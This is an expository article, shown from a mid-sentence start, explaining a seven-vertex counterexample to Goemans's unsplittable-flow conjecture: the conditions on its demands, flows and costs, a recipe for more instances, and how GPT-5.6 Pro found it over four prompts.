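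Rybin's demands do not form such a chain, because 10 does not divide 15. The method would have to begin by rounding the loads to multiples of 10, which is impossible because 15 units must reach terminal 1. The loads can be rounded to multiples of 5. If the cost may not rise, this leaves terminal 2 with 5 units on each of its routes and lowers the cost of the flow from 58 to 55. But then no terminal has a route that carries its whole demand, so the method cannot assign any terminal a single path.

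Ge and colleagues determined which demands allow a counterexample on Rybin's graph. The smallest demand must be less than the largest but more than half of it. In Rybin's instance, it is 2/3 of the largest. This condition agrees with both theorems. It rules out equal demands, and also divisible ones, since a number that divides a larger number is at most half of it.

### Networks with two layers

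In the scheduling version of the problem, the source has an arc to each machine, and each machine has arcs to the jobs it can process. *Unsplittable Flows*, a final course project at MIT by Cho and Wein, explains how a method by David Shmoys and Éva Tardos proves the conjecture for these networks.

The method sorts the pieces of jobs on each machine from the longest job to the shortest and packs them in that order into bins, each holding fractions of jobs that add up to 1. If a piece does not fit in one bin, the method splits it across two. Each job must then go to a single bin that contains a piece of it, and no bin may receive more than one job. This is a matching problem, and its lowest-cost solution in whole jobs costs no more than the fractional plan.

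The order of the bins limits the overload. Every piece in one bin comes from a job at least as long as any job in the next bin, so any job the second bin receives takes no longer than the work that the fractional plan had put in the first bin. The same holds for each later bin and the one before it. Only the job in a machine's first bin has no earlier bin to offset its length, and that job adds at most D.

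In the network with depots p and q, for example, the planner sent a third of t1's demand and a quarter of t2's through p, and these fit into one bin. Depot q needs two bins. The first holds two thirds of t1's demand and a third of t2's, and the second holds the remaining 5/12 of t2's. Since p has only one bin, the two terminals cannot both use p, which rules out the one inadmissible routing and leaves the other three possible.

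A route in such a network crosses only one arc that other terminals can use, so a terminal needs a place in only one bin. In Rybin's network, the free route to terminal 2 crosses three shared arcs, so terminal 2 would need a place in three bins at once to use it. The matching argument does not cover this case.

### Series-parallel networks

*Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* (Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode, 2025) proved the conjecture for a class of networks built up from single arcs. *Mathematical Programming* published the paper online on 29 June 2026, about three weeks before Rybin's post.

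A series-parallel network is either a single arc from a start vertex to an end vertex or a combination of two smaller series-parallel networks. The two can be joined in series, so that the end of one becomes the start of the other, or in parallel, so that they share their start and their end. The two parallel arcs that encode Partition form a series-parallel network, so the class includes hard instances.

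In these networks, every fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable routings whose loads all differ from the flow's by less than D, even if each shipment has its own source. The proof first rearranges the shipments without changing the total load on any arc. A shipment that crosses a component network must enter at the component's start and leave at its end, so parts of different shipments can be exchanged inside it. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues make these exchanges until each component has at most two shipments that are still divided. Finding suitable routings with loads within 2D of the flow's is then fairly easy, but reducing the bound to D takes a more elaborate argument.

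Rybin's network is not series-parallel because of the way its four non-terminal vertices are connected. It also has three dead ends instead of one end vertex, but that could be fixed by adding an end vertex and an arc to it from each terminal, which would create no new path to a terminal.

If the directions of the arcs are ignored, each terminal has exactly two neighbours and can be suppressed, which means deleting it and joining its neighbours directly. Suppressing terminal 1 joins s to v, terminal 2 joins s to w, and terminal 3 joins u to w. The shared arcs already join s to u, u to v, and v to w. Every pair of these four vertices is now joined, so the resulting graph is K4, the complete graph on four vertices. Afrasyab pointed out this structure five days after Rybin's post.

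K4 cannot be built from series and parallel compositions. Any such construction with more than one arc must at some step combine two single arcs. If it combines them in parallel, the finished graph has two arcs between the same pair of vertices. If it combines them in series, the vertex between them has only two neighbours. K4 has neither feature, since each vertex has three neighbours and only one arc joins each pair of vertices.

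Adding vertices and arcs to Rybin's network would not bring it under the theorem either. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg (2026) note in *Pinning on Tight Cuts* that the series-parallel graphs are those that do not contain K4 as a minor, meaning that K4 cannot be produced from them by deleting and contracting edges. Rybin's network contains K4 as a minor, so any larger network that contains his does too.

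### Planar networks

A graph is planar if it can be drawn without crossings. K4 is planar because its six connections don't cross when drawn as straight lines with s, u and w at the corners of a triangle and v in the middle. We recover Rybin's network by placing terminal 1 on the line from s to v, terminal 2 on the line from s to w, and terminal 3 on the line from u to w.

Rybin's first prompt asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case", not a planar one. He may have believed that the planar case was settled, but it was not. Traub and colleagues had proved two theorems for planar networks without directed cycles. If costs do not matter, there is always an unsplittable routing in which the load on each arc differs from the flow's by at most D. If the cost must not rise, there is always one in which it differs by at most 2D. Neither theorem covers Goemans's conjecture, which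 combines the cost condition with an allowance of D.

Both proofs reduce the routing problem to one in discrepancy theory, which studies how closely all-or-nothing choices can approximate a fractional plan on many overlapping groups at once. They first divide the flow into paths that never cross in the drawing and number these paths in the order they leave the source. In Rybin's network this gives six paths. The table also shows the choices the method makes when it ignores costs.

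| Position | Path | Units in the flow | Units in the routing | Running total of the flow minus the routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t3, paid | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | t3, free | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | t2, free | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 4 | t1, free | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | t1, paid | 10 | 15 | −6 |
| 6 | t2, paid | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The numbering is useful because each shared arc carries the paths at consecutive positions. Arc (s,u) carries positions 1 to 4, arc (u,v) carries 2 to 4, and arc (v,w) carries 2 and 3. In other planar networks, an arc's positions may have gaps, but adding or removing all the paths of some terminals always closes them. This does not change the difference between the routing's load and the flow's, because both deliver each terminal's full demand. The load on every arc therefore stays close to the flow if we choose one path per terminal so that the routing is close to the flow on every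 stretch of consecutive positions.

Without costs, a simple rule does this. It goes through the positions in order and chooses a path whenever the running total would not drop below −D/2, here −7.5. Each terminal gets only one path, and if it has none before its last position, it must take the path there. In a planar network, the positions of two terminals never alternate, which prevents these forced choices from pushing the running total outside the range from −D/2 to D/2. In the table, for example, both positions of terminal 1 lie between those of terminal 2. The error on a stretch of positions is the difference between two running totals, so it is at most D.

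For Rybin's flow, the rule puts terminal 2 on its free route and the other two terminals on their paid routes. The shared arcs then carry 25, 10 and 10 units, compared with 24, 14 and 9 in the flow. These loads are very close to the flow's, but the routing costs 60.

A further argument handles costs when each terminal has only two paths and the flow sends half of the terminal's demand along each. Any choice of paths has an opposite, in which every terminal takes its other path. The opposite choice differs from the flow by the same amounts with the signs reversed, so it is equally close to the flow. The costs of the two choices average to the cost of the flow, so at least one of them costs no more than the flow.

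To use this in general, Traub and colleagues write the fraction of each terminal's demand on each path as a binary number and remove the last digit by rounding some fractions up and others down. Pairing the fractions turns the choice of which to round up into a problem with halves. They repeat this until no digits remain after the point. The final round changes the running totals by at most D/2, the round before it by at most D/4, and so on. These changes add up to at most D, so the error on any stretch of positions is at most 2D.

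Rybin's network satisfies this theorem. With an allowance of 2D, or 30 units, the limits on the shared arcs are 54, 44 and 39. All three terminals can take their free routes, which puts 40, 40 and 25 units on these arcs at zero cost. So the network contradicts neither planar theorem, but it proves that the allowance in the theorem with costs cannot drop from 2D to D.

### Earlier attempts at the general case

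Nobody seems to have published a candidate counterexample to Goemans's conjecture before July 2026. In the documented work, researchers tried to prove it, and specialists apparently expected it to be true. Morell and Skutella proposed a stronger version that also limits how far the loads may fall. Traub and colleagues called their planar results "a further positive sign" for the conjecture and its stronger variants.

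Martens, Salazar and Skutella made partial progress on Goemans's conjecture in 2007. According to Traub and colleagues, they showed that every fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable routings with altered demands. Each demand changes by a factor of at most 2, and the altered demands average to the original ones. The result would have proved the conjecture if every routing had kept the original demands.

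Cho and Wein tried to extend the binning proof from two layers of vertices after the source to three. Each route then crosses two arcs that other terminals can use, so it needs a place in two bins at once. They found that the resulting matching problem can have a fractional solution that costs less than any solution in whole routes. In their example, the cheap option for one terminal conflicts with all three options for the other, so any whole choice must include a very expensive option, while a fractional solution can use a third of each cheap one. Similarly, no two terminals in Rybin's network can take their free routes together, but the flow can use part of all three routes. Cho and Wein's example was an abstract matching problem that did not come from a network, so it ruled out a proof method but left the conjecture open. Rybin's network does not decide the three-layer case either, because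 its longest routes have four arcs.

Their other result shows that a proof cannot work if it keeps each terminal on the paths that the fractional flow already uses for it. They drew a network with two terminals that need 1 unit each. The flow divides each demand equally among three paths, and every path of one terminal shares an arc with every path of the other. A shared arc carries 2/3 of a unit in the flow, so its limit is 5/3, but it would carry 2 units if both terminals used it. Any choice of one path per terminal from these six therefore breaks a limit. The network still has an admissible routing by the 1999 theorem, but that routing must use a hybrid path. Cho and Wein say that Goemans already knew such proofs cannot work but, as far as they could tell, had not published this.

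Traub and colleagues explained why two natural ways of improving their planar theorem from 2D to D also fail. One would keep the running totals within D/2 even with costs. This is impossible when a single terminal needs 1 unit and the flow sends 1 percent of it along a free path and the rest along a paid path. Only the free path costs no more than the flow, and choosing it puts the running total off by 0.99, while D/2 is 0.5.

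The other approach would improve the step with halves so that the error on every stretch of positions is at most D/2. Their example against it has three terminals, A, B and C, with demands of 2, 1 and 2. The paths to these terminals leave the source in the order A, B, C, C, B, A, and each carries half of its terminal's demand. Here D/2 is 1, but every choice of paths has an error of at least 1.5 on some stretch. Rybin's network shows that no other approach could have reached D with costs.

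A related problem, ring loading, could have been a warning, because an allowance of D is not always enough there. The network is a ring, and each demand connects its own pair of vertices and must travel as a whole in one of the two directions. Costs play no part. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg summarise the known bounds. Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler proved that an allowance of 1.5D always suffices and that some rings need at least 1.01D. Skutella later raised the lower bound to 1.1D, and Däubel reduced the upper bound to 1.3D.

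But this precedent was weak evidence against Goemans's conjecture. Ring loading has many sources, and the 1999 theorem shows that an allowance of D is enough with a single source and no costs. In both problems, D falls only slightly short. Some rings need an allowance at least a tenth larger than D, and Rybin's network needs one only a fifteenth larger, 16 units instead of 15.

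## Why the numbers work and how to build further instances

Checking all eight routings proves that Rybin's network is a counterexample, but it doesn't show where the demands, flows and costs come from, or why a change of one unit can make the counterexample fail. Ge and colleagues worked out exact conditions for a counterexample on Rybin's graph, and these are simple enough to build new ones by hand.

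### Shares and the conflict polytope

We can write an unsplittable routing as three numbers (y1, y2, y3), where yi is 1 if terminal i takes its free route and 0 if it takes its paid route. For example, (0,1,0) puts only terminal 2 on its free route. The eight routings are the corners of a cube. Since no two terminals can take their free routes together, only four corners are admissible: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

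The fractional flow is also a point in this cube. Its coordinates are the terminals' shares, which in Rybin's flow are 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3.

The weighted averages of the admissible corners form the conflict polytope, here a tetrahedron. A point of the cube belongs to it exactly when

y1 + y2 + y3 ≤ 1.

All four admissible corners satisfy this inequality, so their weighted averages do too. Conversely, any point of the cube that satisfies it is a weighted average of the four corners. Its three coordinates are the weights of the corners with a single 1, and (0,0,0) gets the remaining weight. Rybin's shares sum to 16/15, so his flow lies just outside the polytope.

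Suppose a carrier could switch between admissible routings during the day and wanted to match the fractional flow on average. It would have to use terminal 1's free route for a third of the day, or 8 hours, terminal 2's for 9.6 hours and terminal 3's for 8 hours. No two of these periods may overlap, so together they would take 25.6 hours, which is more than a day, although any two of them would fit.

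The same sum gives the costs. Each paid route costs 30 for the whole demand, so a routing costs 30 × (3 − y1 − y2 − y3). The formula also holds for the fractional flow, with its shares in place of the y's:

30 × (3 − 16/15) = 90 − 32 = 58.

In an admissible routing, the y's add up to at most 1, so the routing costs at least 30 × (3 − 1) = 60. The shares add up to 1/15 more than 1, which gives the gap of 30 × 1/15 = 2.

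The shares must lie outside the polytope, because otherwise the flow would be a weighted average of admissible routings and no costs could produce a counterexample. A plane can always separate a point outside a polytope from the polytope, and the coefficients in the plane's equation can serve as costs. Here the plane is y1 + y2 + y3 = 1. Its coefficients are equal, so sending a whole demand along any of the three paid routes should cost the same, which explains Rybin's unit costs of 2, 3 and 2.

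The costs need not be equal. Let K1, K2 and K3 be the costs of sending the whole demands along the paid routes. Compared with putting everything on paid routes, the flow saves K1/3 + 2K2/5 + K3/3, while an admissible routing saves at most the largest of the three K's. The costs give a counterexample exactly when the flow saves more. If only K2 changes from 30, it can be anything between 25 and 33⅓, which corresponds to a unit cost between 2.5 and 3.33. If only K1 or only K3 changes, it can be anything between 24 and 33, which corresponds to a unit cost between 1.6 and 2.2.

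### Why only the paid arcs need costs

Rybin put costs on just three arcs, (s,t1), (s,t2) and (u,t3). Ge and colleagues prove that if some nonnegative costs on the nine arcs make a flow a counterexample, then suitable costs on these three arcs alone do so as well. Putting costs on the other six arcs therefore doesn't allow any more counterexamples.

Each terminal has only two routes, so the comparison between a routing and the flow depends only on the difference between the costs of those routes. Let Δi be the cost of terminal i's whole demand on its paid route minus the cost on its other route, and let αi be its share. A routing then costs

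Δ1(α1 − y1) + Δ2(α2 − y2) + Δ3(α3 − y3)

more than the flow. If every Δi is nonnegative, we can charge Δi on the paid arc, make everything else free and get the same gap.

The only difficulty is a negative Δi, because arcs may not have negative costs. Δi is negative when the route through more shared arcs costs more, and in that case we set it to zero. This is safe because moving a terminal to its paid route never makes an admissible routing inadmissible. The move reduces the load on shared arcs, and a paid arc always has room for the one terminal it serves.

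The counterexample still works under the new costs. Moving every terminal with a negative Δi to its paid route turns any admissible routing into another admissible routing, which costs more than the flow under the original costs. In the formula for this gap, each moved terminal contributes Δi·αi, which is zero or negative, so dropping these contributions cannot reduce the gap. The remaining terms equal the gap between the original routing and the flow under the new costs, so that gap is positive too.

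### The exact conditions on the flow

Let a, b and c be the amounts that the flow sends along the free routes of terminals 1, 2 and 3, whose demands are d1, d2 and d3. A flow on Rybin's graph is a counterexample for some choice of costs if and only if it satisfies these four conditions:

| Condition | Effect | In Rybin's flow |
|---|---|---|
| d1 + d2 > a + b + D | terminals 1 and 2 overload (s,u) | 25 > 24 |
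| d1 + d3 > a + b + c + D | terminals 1 and 3 overload (u,v) | 30 > 29 |
| d2 + d3 > b + c + D | terminals 2 and 3 overload (v,w) | 25 > 24 |
| a/d1 + b/d2 + c/d3 > 1 | the shares lie outside the polytope | 16/15 > 1 |

The three load conditions follow from the limits. For example, the flow puts a + b + d3 units on (s,u), including all of terminal 3's demand, so the limit there is a + b + d3 + D. If terminals 1 and 2 take their free routes, the load is d1 + d2 + d3. Cancelling d3 from the load and the limit leaves the condition in the table. A pair can exceed the limit on another shared arc only if it also exceeds the limit on the arc listed for it.

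The four conditions are sufficient. The load conditions leave only the four admissible corners, and the share condition puts the flow outside the polytope they span. Setting equal costs on the three routes with nonzero cost then produces the gap.

Showing that all four are necessary takes more work, because one has to prove that a flow is always an average of admissible routings if some pair of terminals can take their free routes together. Suppose terminals i and j conflict, with dj ≤ di. Their amounts on the free routes must then add up to less than di + dj − D, which is at most dj because di is at most D. Since neither demand is smaller than dj, the two shares add up to less than 1. In the timetable, the free-route periods of two conflicting terminals therefore always fit into one day without overlapping.

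Ge and colleagues finish the argument with a known theorem about bipartite graphs. With only three terminals, the timetable is enough.

- **One or two pairs conflict.** If there are two conflicts, one terminal takes part in both. It gets its free route at the start of the day, and the other two get theirs at the end. Those two may overlap, because they don't conflict with each other. A single conflict works the same way, and the third terminal can then go anywhere.
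- **No pair conflicts, but all three free routes together are inadmissible.** The overload must be on (u,v), because on (s,u) and (v,w) the third terminal adds nothing to the load of an admissible pair. It follows that the amounts on the paid routes add up to more than D. No demand exceeds D, so the paid shares add up to more than 1. Laid end to end around the clock, the paid-route periods cover the whole day, and the three terminals are never all on their free routes at once.
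- **Every routing is admissible.** Any timetable works.
- **All three pairs conflict.** The free-route periods must not overlap at all. They fit into a day exactly when the shares add up to at most 1.

So a counterexample on this graph needs all three conflicts and shares that add up to more than 1.

Afrasyab had already identified the triangle of conflicts as the mechanism in July. A triangle is the shortest odd cycle, and in any odd cycle the shares can add up to more than the number of terminals that can take their free routes at once. In a ring of five terminals where each conflicts with its two neighbours, for example, at most two can do so, but shares of just under 1/2 satisfy every pair and add up to almost 2.5. An even ring has no such gap because every second terminal can take its free route.

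He also proved that load limits can encode almost any pattern of conflicts. Given any list of forbidden groups of two or more terminals, he builds a network in which a set of terminals can take their free routes together exactly when it contains no forbidden group. For each group he adds an auxiliary terminal, each of whose routes shares an arc with some member's free route. If every member takes its free route, the arc shared with the auxiliary terminal carries 2 units, because all demands are 1, but its limit is at most 1.75.

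This construction gives each original terminal a share of only 1/4, so the shares of three mutually conflicting terminals add up to 3/4 and fit easily into a day. Conflicts alone are therefore easy to arrange. Combining them with large shares is hard, because every unit added to a free route raises both a share and the limits that create the conflicts.

### Which demands allow a counterexample

On Rybin's graph, only some demands leave room for both. Let D ≥ M ≥ S be the three demands in order of size, and let ρ = S/D. Ge and colleagues prove that a suitable flow exists if and only if terminal 2 has the smallest demand and

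1/2 < ρ < 1 and M/D > ρ² / (3ρ − ρ² − 1).

In Rybin's network ρ is 2/3, and the formula gives (4/9)/(5/9) = 4/5. With the other two demands fixed at 15 and 10, the remaining terminal's demand could therefore be anything above 12 and up to 15. If terminals 1 and 3 have equal demands, as they do in Rybin's network, the bound on M holds whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1.

Terminal 2 is special because b appears in all three load conditions, while a and c each appear in only two. A unit on terminal 2's free route therefore raises the limit on every shared arc, which is worthwhile only if the unit adds a lot to the total share. It adds 1/d2, which is larger when d2 is smaller.

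If Rybin's demands are rearranged so that terminal 2 has demand 15 and one of the others has demand 10, the conflict between terminals 1 and 3 requires a + b + c < 15 + 10 − 15 = 10. No demand is smaller than 10, so the shares add up to less than 1. The same argument works whenever terminal 2 has the middle demand. If terminal 2 has the largest demand, combining two of the load conditions shows that the shares add up to less than 2 − D/M, which is at most 1.

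The lower bound of D/2 has a short proof when terminals 1 and 3 both need D units. The conditions on (s,u) and (v,w) are then a + b < S and b + c < S. Adding them gives a + 2b + c < 2S, and dividing by 2S gives

a/(2S) + b/S + c/(2S) < 1.

If S is at most D/2, then 2S is at most D, so a/D + b/S + c/D is no larger than the left side, and the total share is again below 1.

For larger S, one can ask how big the total share can get before a conflict disappears. Suppose terminal 1 has the largest demand. The best flow is a = D − S, b = 2S − D, c = M − S, which turns all three load conditions into equalities. Its total share is

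4 − ρ − 1/ρ − S/M,

and the bound on M comes from requiring this to exceed 1. For Rybin's demands the best flow is 5, 5 and 5, with a total share of 7/6. This is the changed flow from the discussion of strict limits, in which each pair of terminals lands exactly on a limit. It refutes only the strict version of the conjecture. To refute the usual version, the flow must move slightly back from this point without losing all of the 1/6 by which its shares exceed 1. Ge and colleagues do this by multiplying all three amounts by the same factor, which for these demands can be any number between 6/7 and 1.

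### A recipe for whole numbers

Whole-number instances need a different adjustment. Subtracting one unit from b is enough, because b appears in all three load conditions:

a = d1 − d2, b = 2d2 − D − 1, c = d3 − d2.

GPT-5.6 Pro found this recipe when Ge and colleagues gave it their theory and asked for new counterexamples on the same seven vertices. It takes three whole-number demands and returns a flow for which every pair of terminals exceeds its limit by exactly one unit. On (s,u), for instance, a + b + D equals d1 + d2 − 1. The recipe has these side conditions:

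- d1 > d2 and d3 > d2, so that a and c are positive;
- 2d2 > D + 1, so that b is positive;
- a/d1 + b/d2 + c/d3 > 1.

For demands of 15, 10 and 15, the recipe gives a = 5, b = 20 − 15 − 1 = 4 and c = 5, which is Rybin's flow.

Demands of 9, 7 and 9 give a = 2, b = 14 − 9 − 1 = 4 and c = 2. The shares add up to 2/9 + 4/7 + 2/9 = 64/63. Unit costs of 7, 9 and 7 make each paid route cost 63 for the whole demand. The flow sends 7, 3 and 7 units along the paid routes and costs 49 + 27 + 49 = 125. The conflicts are easy to check:

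| Arc | Fractional load | Limit | Conflicting terminals | Their load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,u) | 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 | 24 | 1 and 2 | 25 |
| (u,v) | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 17 | 1 and 3 | 18 |
| (v,w) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 15 | 2 and 3 | 16 |

Every admissible routing therefore uses at least two paid routes and costs at least 126, one more than the flow.

GPT-5.6 Pro returned six instances after about 25 minutes, none of them a multiple of Rybin's:

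| Demands | Free-route amounts | Unit costs of the paid arcs | Total share | Cost of the flow | Cheapest admissible routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 2 | 7, 9, 7 | 64/63 | 125 | 126 |
| 10, 7, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 5 | 36/35 | 98 | 99 |
| 10, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 41/40 | 79 | 80 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 13/12 | 92 | 96 |
| 15, 12, 16 | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 31/30 | 92 | 93 |
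| 17, 12, 18 | 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 71/68 | 69 | 70 |

The last two instances show that terminals 1 and 3 need not have equal demands. In some instances, the paid routes also differ slightly in cost. For example, with demands of 10, 7 and 10, sending each whole demand along its paid route costs 50, 49 and 50 respectively, so the cheapest admissible routing costs 49 + 50 = 99.

The side condition on the shares can fail even when the demands allow a counterexample. Demands of 15, 14 and 15 give amounts of 1, 12 and 1, and a total share of only about 0.99, because a step of one unit is too large for demands of this size. Doubling the demands to 30, 28 and 30 makes the step relatively smaller, and the recipe then gives amounts of 2, 25 and 2, with a total share of about 1.03.

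If the recipe fails for some whole-number demands, as it does for the smaller ones, every other whole-number flow fails for them too. Each load condition must hold with at least one unit to spare, and the proof of the maximum share implies that this lowers the best possible total by 1/d2. The recipe's total is lower by exactly that amount, so no whole-number flow can do better.

This also settles how small the numbers can be. When terminals 1 and 3 both need D units, the condition on the shares simplifies to

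(2d2 − D)(D − d2) > D.

For Rybin's demands this is 5 × 5 > 15, and for 9, 7 and 9 it is 5 × 2 > 9. The product on the left is at most D²/8, reached when d2 is three quarters of D, so D must be greater than 8. Lowering the demand of terminal 1 or terminal 3 only reduces the total share, so making those two demands unequal doesn't help. Any counterexample on this graph with whole-number demands and flows must therefore have a largest demand of at least 9, as the instance with demands of 9, 7 and 9 does.

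Larger numbers allow a wider gap in cost. The total share can get arbitrarily close to 4 − 2√2, about 1.172, if terminals 1 and 3 have equal demands and terminal 2 needs about 71 percent as much. Demands of 1,000, 707 and 1,000 give amounts of 293, 413 and 293. With unit costs of 707, 1,000 and 707, the flow costs 1,293,698 and the cheapest admissible routing costs 1,414,000, which is 9.3 percent more, compared with 3.4 percent in Rybin's network. If sending a terminal's full demand on its paid route costs the same for all three terminals, the gap on this graph is always below 9.4 percent.

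### What the graph contributes

The recipe changes the numbers but keeps the graph. To find out why this graph works, Ge and colleagues removed the three arcs with nonzero cost. The remaining six arcs form a tree, with the chain s → u → v → w, a branch from v to terminal 1, and two branches from w to terminals 2 and 3. Each terminal has only one path from the source, so every flow on the tree is unsplittable and the tree alone can't give a counterexample.

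They then added bypass arcs. A bypass enters a terminal from a vertex on that terminal's tree route and skips at least one arc of the chain. Each terminal can have at most one bypass, which starts at s or u for terminal 1 and at s, u or v for terminals 2 and 3.

One or two bypasses are never enough for a counterexample. With one bypass, only one terminal has a choice, and either choice changes every load by at most D, so the flow is an average of two admissible routings. With two bypasses, two terminals have a choice, and any timetable works if they don't conflict. If they do conflict, their shares add up to less than 1, so their free-route periods fit into a day without overlapping.

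The three bypasses can be placed in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways. Terminals 2 and 3 have the same position in the tree, so placements that differ only by swapping them are equivalent, which leaves 12 cases. Only one of these, Rybin's, allows a counterexample.

Explaining why the others fail requires knowing which terminals' choices affect the load on each shared arc. A terminal's choice does so only if its tree route uses the arc and its bypass route does not.

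Ten of the 18 placements have a bypass from v into terminal 2 or terminal 3. That terminal's choice affects only (v,w), which terminal 1 never uses, so the two terminals cannot conflict. That leaves at most two pairs that can conflict, and the timetable always works.

In the other eight placements, the bypasses into terminals 2 and 3 start at s or u, so all three choices affect (u,v). In six of these placements, terminal 1 can conflict with another terminal only on an arc that all three choices affect. Its two conflicts then require a + b + c to be less than both d1 + d2 − D and d1 + d3 − D. Since no demand exceeds D, a + b + c must be less than each of the three demands. The shares therefore add up to less than 1, and all three periods fit into a day.

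In one of these six placements, all three bypasses start at s. The hand check of this network with Rybin's numbers showed that terminals 1 and 2 could take their free routes together. The classification implies that no other demands, flow or costs would make it a counterexample either.

Only Rybin's placement and its mirror image remain. In both, the bypass into terminal 1 and one of the other two bypasses start at s, and the last starts at u. In Rybin's version, the bypass from u enters terminal 3, so both routes to terminal 3 cross (s,u) and the choice between them does not affect the load on that arc. Terminals 1 and 2 can then conflict on an arc whose limit does not rise with c. Their conflict requires only a + b < d1 + d2 − D, which allows the total share to exceed 1.

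The classification proves that Rybin's graph is minimal only within this family, which has a fixed tree and at most one bypass into each terminal. Ge and colleagues also found counterexamples that start from other trees, and nobody has proved that a graph outside the family needs seven vertices or nine arcs. Ge and colleagues chose their tree by working backward from Rybin's network, so someone searching before July 2026 would have had no particular reason to start with that tree.

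## How GPT-5.6 Pro found the network and why it had been missed

GPT-5.6 Pro found the network without using the construction from a tree and three bypasses, which Ge and colleagues worked out afterwards. The public transcript of Rybin's conversation contains four short prompts and more than five hours of reasoning. The model spent most of that time on candidates that failed, and the seven-vertex graph appears only in the last round. The transcript is fairly clear about how the model found the numbers, but not about how it found the graph.

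### Four short prompts

| Round | What Rybin asked for | Reasoning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A structured counterexample to the general, "non-planar" case | 53 minutes |
| 2 | More research and a complete, unconditional counterexample | 89 minutes |
| 3 | More searching, with a clear strategy drawn from a deeper understanding of the problem | 94 minutes |
| 4 | A complete counterexample instead of further partial results | 88 minutes |

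The times that Ge and colleagues report add up to 5 hours and 24 minutes. Zucker, in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, copied the same four messages from the chat the day after Rybin's post, so the wording of the prompts is not in doubt. The prompts total 58 words, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* ("ChatGPT may have refuted a nearly 30-year-old mathematical conjecture", 2026).

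None of these words describes a graph, a number or a method. The only technical hint was "non-planar", which was if anything misleading, since the network the model found is planar. But Rybin did set the direction by asking for a counterexample and never for a proof. He also kept the search going each of the three times the model stopped without a counterexample. If he had accepted its first answer, the search would have ended after 53 minutes.

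After his degree in Moscow, Rybin continued his studies at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Life.ru lists his earlier work in combinatorics, optimisation and algorithms that use machine learning. Nikitas describes him as a co-founder of the AI company Autokernel and reports that Rybin said he had spent many weeks on the problem before he turned to ChatGPT.

It is hard to tell how much the weeks of unsuccessful work contributed. Zucker argues that Rybin needed no meaningful expertise, except perhaps enough to know that this problem was worth asking about, and that anyone could have sent the same messages. The prompts support this. But those weeks may have persuaded Rybin to look for a counterexample when specialists were mostly trying to prove the conjecture.

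A user can even leave the choice of problem to the model. Zucker gives the example of Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate who asked ChatGPT to pick an unsolved conjecture from an online list and refute it. Hempstead announced a counterexample the day after Rybin's post and wrote that he had never heard of the conjecture before.

According to PCWPlus.hu, Rybin does not think AI will soon make mathematicians redundant. An AI system that can try many possibilities for hours is well suited to finding counterexamples, but in his view people still have to recognise which problems matter, check the answers and relate them to the rest of mathematics.

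### Failed candidates and partial results

In the first round, the model worked on the small modules, which kept failing because of hybrid paths. To test a candidate, it used the version of the conjecture without costs and checked whether the flow was a weighted average of admissible routings. On graphs without directed cycles, this test covers all nonnegative costs at once, so the model did not have to guess specific costs.

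By its own count, the model tested 7,248 small layered instances and 378 larger random networks without directed cycles. None was a counterexample.

Searching layered networks may have made the counterexample harder to find. In a layered network, as the term is usually defined, all paths to a given terminal have the same number of arcs. In Rybin's network, one route to terminal 1 has one arc and the other has three. If the model used the usual definition, its 7,248 layered instances could have included the graph it eventually found only in a larger version, with extra vertices along the routes that have a cost.

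During the second and third rounds, the model began to explain why its attempts had failed. It proved that no graph with equal demands can give a counterexample, in effect rediscovering the classical rounding result for that case. It also worked out why one of its constructions, built around two terminals, had failed. Ge and colleagues think these results pointed towards a network with several terminals and unequal demands, in which the conflict involves the whole network rather than a single module.

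Rybin's network fits that description, but so do countless others. The partial results ruled out some bad choices but didn't single out any graph. After almost four hours, the model still had no counterexample.

### Three inequalities

The seven-vertex graph appeared in the fourth round. The model then simplified the choice of numbers by giving terminals 1 and 3 the same demand and the same share, while terminal 2 kept a demand of its own, as the result on equal demands required. This left only three unknowns:

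- β is the demand of terminal 2, measured in units of the other two demands, and is at most 1.
- r is the share of terminal 1 and also of terminal 3.
- q is the share of terminal 2.

The model stated three inequalities that together guarantee a counterexample. Rybin's values are β = 2/3, r = 1/3 and q = 2/5.

| Inequality | Effect | At Rybin's values |
|---|---|---|
| β(1 − q) > r | terminal 2 conflicts with terminals 1 and 3 | 2/5 > 1/3 |
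| 2r + βq < 1 | terminals 1 and 3 conflict | 14/15 < 1 |
| 2r + q > 1 | the three shares add up to more than 1 | 16/15 > 1 |

Multiplying by 15 gives the whole numbers in Rybin's network. The demands 1, 2/3 and 1 become 15, 10 and 15, and the amounts on the free routes become 5, 4 and 5.

These inequalities are the symmetric case of the four conditions that Ge and colleagues later proved for all flows on this graph. When terminals 1 and 3 have the same demand and share, the conditions on (s,u) and (v,w) are identical, which leaves three. The model's output gave the inequalities only as sufficient conditions. The later theorem shows that they are also necessary, so the simplified search missed no symmetric counterexample on this graph.

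Numbers that satisfy these conditions are easy to find. For β = 2/3, the suitable pairs (q, r) form a triangle that covers 1/24 of the square of possible shares. If β, q and r are all chosen at random between 0 and 1, about one attempt in 70 succeeds. Given the graph and the symmetric form, the model could have found a counterexample by trial and error in a fraction of a second.

### Computation or theory

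The transcript does not show how the model arrived at the graph or how rigorously it derived its three inequalities. Ge and colleagues suggest that repeated failures had narrowed the possibilities until this graph was one of fairly few left. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a step nobody outside can inspect.

The costs also appear without explanation. The three routes with nonzero cost all have the same cost, which is easier to explain than the choice of graph because it matches the equal weights of the three shares in the third inequality. But the transcript does not show whether the model reasoned this way.

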